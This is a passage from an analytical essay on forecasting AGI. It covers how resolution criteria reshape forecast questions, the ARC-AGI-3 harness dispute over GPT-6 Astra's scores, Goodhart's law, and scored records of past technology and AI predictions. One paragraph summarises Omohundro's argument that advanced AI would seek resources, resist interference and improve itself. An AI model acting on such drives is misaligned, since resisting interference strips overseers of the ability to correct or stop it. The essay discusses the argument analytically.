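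Forecasters can prevent this by writing resolution criteria in advance. But the criteria replace the question people care about with one that somebody can answer, and the two questions may have different answers. Forecasting groups have used a list of tests, a named person's judgment or a panel's vote, and each changes the question differently.

### A list of tests

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, opened two questions of this kind in 2020. The easier one requires a single software system that can do four things:

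- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person
- score at least 90% on Winograd problems, which take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
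- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

An older copy of the Metaculus page is titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The site has since renamed the target "weakly general AI", presumably because fewer people now think passing these tests would amount to AGI.

The harder question is about the "first general AI system". According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to identify it as a machine. It must also assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware. It must average 90% on a large set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and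 solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A list is useful because people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on whether a machine has built a model car. But the list's requirements can change. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which preserves the Metaculus page from February 2026, includes the 90% average but not the 75% minimum. A system that averages 92% but gets 70% in law would pass that version and fail one that includes the minimum.

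Sarma and colleagues argue that concrete criteria narrow the target, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier. That seems right for most of the tests, but a system has to pass all of them, so one odd condition can delay the result long after the others are easy. The SAT condition, for example, allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the public web probably exceeds that limit, however good its mathematics. The Loebner contest has stopped running, and Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* as "Ambiguous". No company has an obvious commercial reason to test how its best model performs after a hundred hours of Montezuma's Revenge.

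This may help explain why the forecast dates have moved later while AI has improved. The median for the easier question was January 2026 in July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By June 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 23 June 2028, with the middle half of the distribution running from November 2026 to March 2032. For the harder question, the median was April 2030 in February 2025 and April 2033 a year later. Longterm Wiki's copy from mid-March 2026 gives September 2032. Some forecasters may have become more sceptical about AI, and others may have read the conditions more carefully, but the medians alone don't show how much each contributed to the change.

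Both questions can also be resolved in other ways. A "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass is enough, which leaves the decision to companies with a commercial interest in the answer. The question's author and two experts of his choice can also decide by majority vote. A list therefore still depends on somebody's judgement when a case is unclear. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a handful of traders give a 76% chance that the system satisfying the harder list will not deserve to be called AGI. The market's creator will resolve it according to whether he or she feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

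### A named judge

A 2022 tournament made Nick Bostrom the sole judge of whether a forecast about AGI had come true. Its organisers asked superforecasters and domain experts whether he would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

Bostrom can take into account abilities that nobody thought to list in 2022, and developers can't train a model to pass a test that exists only in his head. The price is that the forecast is now partly about Bostrom. He might have a very demanding idea of AGI, decline to comment, or die before 2030. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a chance of a, and thinks Bostrom would affirm it with probability c if it existed and e if it did not, the probability she should report is

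a × c + (1 − a) × e.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 12% chance of AGI by 2030. She thinks the forecast has a 60% chance of being judged true if AGI arrives by then and a 2% chance if it doesn't, so her answer is (0.12 × 0.6) + (0.88 × 0.02), or about 9%. A colleague thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, a 30% chance that the forecast would then be judged true, and no chance that it would be judged true otherwise. He also answers 9%. He thinks AGI by 2030 is more than twice as likely as she does, but they will get the same score whatever happens.

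### A vote by a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that asked the Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

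The median expert thought such a majority was 80% likely. The widely quoted median year of 2050 is conditional on this happening at all, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 63%. The experts' conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because the medians for different questions need not come from the same people.

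A majority vote depends less on one person's quirks than Bostrom's verdict does, and the written definition gives the voters something to apply. But no member could test a system on the work of every office occupation, so most would have to base their votes on reports and impressions. They may also read the definition differently. In its own footnote, the Institute paraphrases it as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a harder standard than the 90th percentile. Members who have published forecasts have a reason to vote for the answer that makes them right. Many of the people who will vote in 2050 have not yet been invited. The definition also excludes systems that a company keeps for its own research, as the most capable systems in *AI 2027* are at first.

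### One benchmark, two scores

Even with a single test, people can disagree over whether a system has passed. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games that come without instructions or a stated goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people could solve every game and every leading model scored below 1%.

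The score for each level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes twice as many actions as that player scores 25%. One that finishes every level with 26% more actions scores about 63%, so a score in the sixties need not mean that the model failed a third of the games.

Much of the dispute concerns the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes its moves back. In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each move. OpenAI ran the model with two of its own settings, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material, and got 38.3%. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, replied that a harness built for the games was not allowed.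 He accepted general settings that every customer could use, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize therefore tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the benchmark, meaning scores could rise no further. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

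The harness explains the difference between Astra's two scores, but much of the progress since July must have come from the model, because OpenAI's earlier model scored only 38.3% with similar settings. The Next Web's headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), is therefore only partly right. The 99.9% score is more relevant to a forecast about what a company can deliver, since its customers can also use the settings that produced it. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

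Neither figure is enough to establish whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and a perfect score shows this only for one family of games. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks.

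OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and ARC Prize published its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new model scored 100%, again with a provider adapter. The winner of the foundation's open competition, whose entries have to run offline, scored 72.56%. The 100% score still depends on the set-up that people were arguing about in July.

### When developers aim at the test

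ARC Prize had a good reason to distrust special harnesses. The Decoder described a test by ARC Prize and Duke University in which Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had solved the familiar game for the model.

This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose one change to a model would improve its general ability and raise its test score by two points, while another would raise the score by five points and improve nothing else. A team that can make only one of these changes, and judges them by the score, will choose the second. After hundreds of such choices, the score is a less reliable measure of general ability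 than it was when nobody was trying to raise it.

One defence is to keep the test secret. ARC Prize bases its official scores on unpublished games, which makes Astra's result hard to dismiss as memorisation. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a test in which a judge can invent any task and the system learns of it only when the test begins. Developers would find it much harder to prepare for such a test, but two judges might reach opposite verdicts on the same system, which is also the main weakness of relying on Bostrom.

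Saturation is a separate problem that can occur even if every point on the test reflects real ability. Once several systems score close to 100%, the test can't show which is best or how much further any of them has to go. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. ARC-AGI-3 saturated in about six months with the provider adapter. Anyone who listed tests in 2020 for a question that may stay open until the 2030s had to guess which ones would still be informative by then.

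### Uneven abilities

Some researchers think that no test could mark the arrival of AGI, because there is no single threshold for a machine to cross. AI systems have "jagged" abilities, meaning they are far better than most people in some fields and far worse in others. GPT-6.2 Astra plays unfamiliar games perfectly with the right supporting software. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own results, the model got only 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports right on all five attempts.

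An average score can't settle whether a machine is smarter than a person, because the result depends on how much each ability counts, and nothing about the machine determines which weights are correct. Suppose a machine scores 100 on games and 60 on office work, while a person scores 80 on both. Their averages are equal if the two count equally, but the machine's is higher if games count for more, and the person's is higher if office work does. Sarma and colleagues describe an index by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and others that covers ten areas of human cognition and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Those figures also depend on how much each area counts.

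But if the machine scores 85 on games and 81 on office work, it wins with any weights. "Better than people at every task", which is roughly the HLMI definition, is therefore a coherent threshold, however uneven the machine's abilities were beforehand. I think this refutes the claim that no threshold can exist, but it leaves open whether this one is useful. A machine's weakest ability determines when it crosses the threshold, so it could transform most of the economy, or become very dangerous, years earlier. Nobody can list every task either, for the same reason that Kauffman could not list every use of a screwdriver. And definitions that say "nearly all" tasks, as the usual definition of superintelligence does, bring back the argument over which exceptions matter.

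### One system, three verdicts

A hypothetical system called Delta goes on sale in 2034. It passes the two-hour Turing test, assembles the model Ferrari, averages 94% on the exam questions with no subject below 80%, and solves 93% of the programming problems. It costs half as much as human labour. It outperforms top-decile professionals on at least 90% of the relevant tasks in every office occupation except psychotherapy, where the figure is 75%. It learns new computer games as efficiently as people do, but nobody has compared it with people at learning most other skills.

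Delta is a general AI system by Metaculus's harder list. It is not AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because that definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and Delta falls short in psychotherapy. Nobody knows yet whether it is AGI by ARC Prize's definition. Finding one skill that Delta learns more slowly than people would show that it is not, but no number of successful tests could prove that it can learn every skill a human can.

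A forecaster who had given AGI by the end of 2034 a probability of 0.8 would get a very good score of 0.04 under the Metaculus list and a very poor 0.64 under the Institute's definition. Under ARC Prize's definition, she would not have a score yet. If most of the Institute's panel decided that psychotherapy was too small an exception to matter and voted that AGI existed, her score under the Institute's definition would change from 0.64 to 0.04, even though Delta had not changed.

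## How have earlier forecasts of technology and of thinking machines done?

Today's forecasts of AGI are still unresolved, but the record of earlier forecasts may give some indication of how they will do. Few twentieth-century forecasters wrote resolution criteria, so anyone scoring their forecasts has to decide, decades later, what they meant. A handful of researchers have tried to score them, some for technology in general and some for thinking machines.

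### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, assessed the list after the century ended. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each forecast on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that the innovation had not arrived but still might, and a 5 meant that the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average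 rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met this standard.

Averaging the scores can hide disagreement among the judges. If four judges gave a forecast a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, it would pass, although half the panel thought it had not happened. The judges differed greatly over how many forecasts had come true. They agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as direct satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and least about ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

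Albright also compared the forecasts by field. The Bell Labs abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* lists nine fields, including defence, aerospace, materials, health and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field. Kahn and Wiener were right about pervasive business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication, but wrong about human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright argues that computing did better because by 1967 it already had a sustained trend of rising capability and falling cost. Cheaper computers let more people experiment with them, and their experiments kept the trend going.

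Even in computing, people who foresaw growth could underestimate its scale. In 1968 the electronics company RCA predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000, but by 1989 the country had an estimated 45 million. Kahn and Wiener avoided this kind of mistake partly because they used the word "pervasive" instead of giving a number.

The 80% success rate applies to forecasts of AGI only if they belong in the same reference class. Kahn and Wiener's best computing forecasts needed only more and cheaper versions of what engineers could already build in 1967, and people disagree about whether the same is true of AGI.

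Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better than 45%. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of a second list in the book. It contains 25 "less likely" possibilities, which the authors called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 correspond to probabilities from about 17% to 83%, so everything on the main list should have been above 83%. If they gave each of the hundred a probability of 0.9 and 45 came true, their average Brier score was

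0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45,

far worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 0.5 every time. In their defence, they also wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks they meant this about their broad scenarios and not about the list.

### How the scorer changes the score

Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, had found accuracy of about 67% for forecasts by himself, his colleagues and the magazine editor Ed Cornish. He wondered why Albright's figure was so much lower, so he graded the same hundred forecasts, trying to be strict. He judged that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close. Counting the close ones as correct would have raised the figure to 74%.

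Vague wording gives graders much of this freedom. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) compares checkable forecasts with uncheckable ones. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was strictly wrong but would have been useful to anyone who relied on it. A 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". This came true in 1997 if beating the world chess champion is enough, but it failed if the machine also has to do the other things that people with high IQs do.

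The forecasts that people remember are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people make a thousand bold forecasts and a hundred are right. Later writers quote all hundred successes, because they are remarkable, but only twenty of the nine hundred failures. Their readers would see a success rate of 83%, when the real rate was 10%. A writer who collects foolish predictions for amusement would make the success rate look too low instead. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on examples chosen in one of these two ways.

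Better samples exist, but he has learned less from them than he hoped. A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were, since anyone can be right by predicting that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a president will still be in office, random guesses would be right half the time, which gives a baseline for judging forecasters. But nobody knows how often random guesses about high-IQ machines would have been right. Most of the forecasters he studied also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

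These difficulties apply to the favourable studies too. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti judged that a group of 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 had been quite accurate overall. Muehlhauser lists their paper, along with Albright's, among studies that suffer from many of the same problems.

Some studies have compared forecasting methods instead of calculating one overall success rate. Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, examined past technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), she found that a forecast's method and how far ahead it looked mattered more than most of its other features. Forecasters who extended quantitative trends did better on timing than those who relied on opinion. This difference may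 be due to the subject rather than the method, because forecasters choose their own methods and may choose to extend a trend when the subject has a steady one. Muehlhauser later commissioned a follow-up on longer forecasts. Mullins set out to check at least four hundred of them in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), but Muehlhauser found those results hard to learn from as well.

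The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking political experts questions with fixed answers, some about events 25 years ahead. When he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year questions and none of the 25-year ones had resolved. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance when forecasting three to five years ahead, though Muehlhauser says it fell less than he had assumed from others' descriptions.

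### Experts who said it could not be done

Kahn and Wiener mostly expected too much. Experts have also dismissed inventions that were about to arrive, and people who worry about AI often cite them. Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on why AGI may come without warning, both use the same three cases:

- In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". The next morning, in Ord's telling, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.
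- In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Within four years Fermi was in charge of the first one.
- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. They flew two years later.

Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agrees with Ord that nobody should bet humanity's survival on such denials, but thinks the three cases support the point less clearly than they seem to. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, so the forecast contributed to its own failure. Rutherford may even have been trying to hide a possible weapon. Fermi, when asked, said that by "remote" he meant ten per cent, so he may have been well calibrated but unlucky. The only evidence for Wright's prediction is a speech he gave in 1908, when he had reason to make his success sound surprising. If he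 did make it, he may have been expressing frustration on a bad day.

Readers of Aird's essay disputed some of this. If a dismissive remark can prompt the discovery it dismisses, technology is even harder to predict than Ord said. Fermi's estimate of ten per cent still meant that one of the best-informed people in the world thought a chain reaction would probably not happen. And most people who hear an expert say "remote possibility" will assume that he means far less than one chance in ten, so even an expert whose private estimate is reasonable can mislead the public. The physicist Isidor Rabi told Fermi at the time that a ten per cent chance of dying was not remote.

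Aird's more serious objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky could have found a few examples of mistaken experts in the whole history of technology whether experts are wrong 1% of the time or 99%. The examples are therefore almost no evidence of which is nearer the truth. One reply is that the relevant history contains fewer cases than it seems to. Any list of the hundred most important technologies would include nuclear energy and flight, so if these two cases hold up, important inventions have surprised leading experts at least 2% of the time. Even 2% is enough to matter when the invention could be very dangerous.

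Evans points out in *Not even wrong* that plenty of inventions that looked like toys never became anything else. He thinks one needs a theory of why a particular toy will or won't improve, whereas enthusiasts sometimes take ridicule itself as a good sign because people also laughed at the Wright brothers.

### Ninety-five dates for thinking machines

The most cited study of AI forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It draws on 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected from literature published since 1950. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for something like human-level AI, 62 of them from people with relevant expertise and 33 from journalists, writers and other amateurs.

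Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and if the predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down, so Vinge's 2005 to 2030 would become 2017. For a survey he took the median expert's answer. When somebody gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used it unadjusted, because the database contained roughly as many of each. He had to guess what some phrases meant. "Within thirty years", written in 1970, becomes 1985 if it describes a range and 2000 if it describes a deadline.

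Experts' predicted dates for AI were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and colleagues later calculated that, leaving out dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Part of this spread arises because the predictions were made in different years. Two people who predicted AI "in twenty years", one in 1960 and the other in 2010, gave dates fifty years apart, although they agreed about how far off it was.

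Measuring how far ahead people looked avoids that problem, and it produced the study's best-known result. Twenty-one of the 62 experts (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added no visible value on this question and might be using the same psychological shortcuts as everyone else. One popular explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will prove her wrong during her career.

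But a person can keep saying "twenty years" without any such motive. Suppose she thinks that AI needs a breakthrough that has a 3.5% chance of happening in any given year, whatever has happened before. The chance that it still hasn't happened after twenty years is 0.965²⁰, or about 0.49, so her median estimate is about twenty years away. If ten years pass without a breakthrough and she has no reason to change the 3.5%, her median will still be about twenty years away. Her predicted date will keep moving later without any mistake in her reasoning, although she may be wrong about the 3.5%.

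The similarity to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction made in 1970 could fail by 2012 only if its date was less than 42 years away, so the failed group could not include many long-range predictions. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every predicted date that had passed was necessarily wrong. The comparison suggests that people had not changed how they choose dates, which is a fair reason for suspicion, but it can't show that the later dates are wrong.

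Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict wonderful technologies for the last moment at which they could still benefit. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would one day copy their minds into computers, and noticed that the dates tended to fall around each predictor's seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, later turned this observation into a law and named it after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 of the predictors in their data. Only 12 of them, or 22%, had chosen a date within five years of their expected death. About 17% would have done so by chance if the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, so the result gives the law little support.

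This test covers the strict version of the law, in which AI arrives just as the predictor is about to die. It doesn't rule out a general tendency to predict that AI will arrive within one's lifetime. But these data give little support for dismissing a forecast because the forecaster is ageing and afraid of death.

### A second look at the database

In 2015 the research group AI Impacts re-examined this evidence. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* says that errors in the original analysis cast doubt on the similarity between expert and non-expert predictions. Even if the similarity is real, AI Impacts considers it only weak evidence against the experts, because non-experts may have got their dates by asking experts or reading their books.

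AI Impacts accepts that most individual predictions must be wrong by decades because they disagree so much, but it thinks the predictions taken together could still be informative. If ten people give dates ten years apart, from 2030 to 2120, at least nine of them will be wrong by five years or more. A reader who treats the ten answers as a range of uncertainty, and expects AI sometime between 2030 and 2120, may still be right.

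Some of the disagreement also came, and still comes, from people answering different questions. When an interviewer asked researchers about machines "roughly as good as humans", Pei Wang took this to mean machines that process information on the same principles as people. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

In its re-examination, AI Impacts found two biases that it considered plausible and large enough to matter, both of which make published dates too early. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. AI Impacts's rough guesses are that the first bias moves the median about two decades earlier and the second moves it less than another decade. Anyone using these figures to correct a modern forecast would need to know how the forecast came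 to be made, because a survey of a whole field should suffer less from the second bias than a collection of volunteered remarks.

AI Impacts judges that, overall, AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. Armstrong and colleagues had reached a harsher verdict in 2014. The milder judgement seems right, because much of the damaging evidence has an innocent explanation, but it is no reason to trust any one expert's predicted date.

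### Five famous predictions

Databases treat every prediction alike, so Armstrong and colleagues also studied five well-known ones in detail. They asked how reliable each should have looked at the time and how it turned out.

The first is the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wanted ten people to spend two months on machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. The organisers were the best experts available. Some had built computers or invented programming languages, they divided the problem sensibly, and they had often succeeded by starting with a simple model and improving it. Computers could already do long calculations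 that only very clever people could do by hand, so understanding a sentence looked easy by comparison, but it turned out to be far harder. Armstrong and colleagues call the predictions very wrong, although "a significant advance" is vague enough for a generous grader to disagree. The organisers were mainly wrong about how difficult the work would be. Machines now use language fluently, but getting there took more than sixty years.

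Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked AI research in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He observed that AI researchers tended to have an early success, make grand claims, run into unexpected difficulties and then stall, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way. His reason was that people use context to resolve ambiguous sentences and recognise objects without conscious reasoning, while the programs of the time could do neither. Armstrong and colleagues think he was often right, and for the right reasons. A reasonable person in 1965 would have mistakenly trusted the computer scientists over him.

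But Dreyfus also claimed that digital computers might be near their limit, and that researchers would eventually have to consider machines that were not digital. Digital computers have since surpassed every human at chess and, in 2011, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay. They now run language models that routinely handle the sort of sentences he thought would defeat them. Dreyfus had correctly identified what was wrong with the methods of his day, but he assumed that nobody would find better ones. Someone who assessed his forecasts in 1985 would have rated them highly and might have trusted his claim about the limit too.

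Sceptics can build up a deceptively good record by repeating the same forecast every year. If someone predicts each January that no machine will pass a certain test that year, and one first passes in the fiftieth year, she will have been right 98% of the time, but her record is very little help in predicting when she will be wrong.

In 1980, John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. His answers could be perfect although he understood nothing, and he argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. This argument, known as the Chinese room, was not meant as a prediction and sets no limit on what computers can do, but Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the intuitions behind it: that work on the difference between manipulating symbols and understanding them would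 help people design AI, that the symbol-based programs of the time would fail, and that a project using brain-like components would have a better chance than one using ordinary programming. They judged the first two correct and the third too early to call.

This scoring is generous to the philosopher because the predictions were chosen in 2014, when everybody knew that symbolic AI had declined. A different reader of the same essay might have chosen others. The third prediction would still be hard to settle, because the leading systems now are neural networks, which borrow loosely from the brain but run as programs on ordinary chips. Both sides could claim to have been right.

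Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on "AI drives" describes how advanced machines would behave but gives no date. Like the pessimists who say that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to seek resources and resist interference, he argued that even a machine built only to play good chess would do both, and would also try to improve itself. Armstrong and colleagues think it almost certain that an AI could develop such drives, but the claim that most AIs would develop them strongly enough to be dangerous requires further assumptions. For instance, many people don't try to become more rational or more powerful, so anyone who makes this stronger claim has to explain why machines would be different. Omohundro's paper is therefore more convincing as a warning than as a forecast.

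### Scoring Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil is the remaining case, and the only one of the five with enough dated predictions to count. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in detail. Armstrong and colleagues divided that description into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who worked through them in random order. They allowed two years' grace, so a statement counted as true if it was true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments:

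| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

Armstrong and colleagues add the first two rows and give Kurzweil a score of 42%. Counting only the first row would lower it to 27%, while leaving the unclassifiable answers out of the total would raise it to 48%. The researchers consider 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific and not obvious in 1999.

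Kurzweil's own reckoning was much higher. Reviews that he commissioned gave him 102 out of 108, or 94%, and 127 out of 147, or 86%. Luu's *Futurist predictions* puts his accuracy at 7%. The scores differ partly because the graders divided up his predictions differently and some were more lenient than others, but a spread this wide shows that a percentage alone is a poor measure of a forecaster's accuracy.

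Armstrong and colleagues doubt that Kurzweil learns from his mistakes, because he gave his forecasts higher marks than the volunteers did, and a forecaster who thinks he was right 94% of the time has no reason to change his methods. They trust his model of steadily improving computers more than his personal judgement about what will follow from it.

They limit that trust to computing. They test a trend that comes with no explanation by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law does well, since it is hard to think of a modern industrial world in which computers would not have kept improving. Kurzweil's broader law of accelerating returns, which covers biological evolution and the whole history of technology, does badly. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed complex life by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have delayed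 the Industrial Revolution. The test can't show when AGI will arrive, but it gives some support to the part of Kurzweil's case for 2029 that rests on Moore's law.

### What a bad record is evidence for

People often hear that experts have been predicting thinking machines in twenty years since the 1950s, and conclude that thinking machines must still be a long way off. This doesn't follow. Suppose somebody gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance before consulting any experts. Suppose too that experts are so poor at this that 60% of them would say "by 2040" if it were true, and 60% would say so if it were false. When she hears an expert say it, Bayes' theorem gives

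(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.3,

so she should stay at 30%. For the experts' announcements to make AGI less likely, they would have to say "soon" more often when it is far away than when it is near. Nobody has shown that, and forecasters in tournaments since 2022 have mostly expected too little progress in AI.

Seventy years of research have not produced AGI, and this is evidence for later dates. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is. If something has failed to happen in n years, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will happen in the next m years is m ÷ (n + m + 1). Counting from the Dartmouth summer of 1956, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%, which is lower than many current forecasts but far from zero. The rule ignores everything researchers have learned since 1956,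 so it would give the same answer if AI had made no progress.

The poor record of past forecasts is a reason to be less confident in both early and late dates for AGI. Someone who was 95% sure that AGI would arrive by 2030 should move some of that probability to later decades. Experts who said "never" or "not for fifty years" have a poor record too, so someone who was 95% sure that AGI would not arrive before 2080 should move some probability to the next twenty years.

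## How far can expert surveys and forecasting tournaments be trusted?

Most of the old predictions about thinking machines came from people who volunteered them, whereas a survey also reaches researchers who would otherwise have kept quiet. As early as 1972, Donald Michie surveyed people attending a lecture series at University College London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence would take fifty years or more. They were right, and their answers don't fit the popular story that experts always predict it will take twenty years.

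Modern surveys are larger and more careful than earlier ones, but they still only collect opinions. Forecasting tournaments also ask about nearer events and score the answers, which gives some indication of which forecasters are more reliable.

### How AI Impacts arrives at a date

The most widely quoted surveys come from AI Impacts, which questioned machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It emails people who have recently published at leading venues, which in 2016 and 2022 were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023 AI Impacts paid participants, and 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those it contacted.

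The main question is when HLMI will be feasible. Respondents should ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and assume that science continues without major disruption. This target is harder than those in earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that AI Impacts adapted its definition from one that required a machine to carry out only most human professions, and only as well as a typical person. The survey that used the older definition, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had a median of 2040, while the 2016 survey gave 2061. Someone who compared the two dates without reading the definitions might conclude that researchers had lost confidence in AI.

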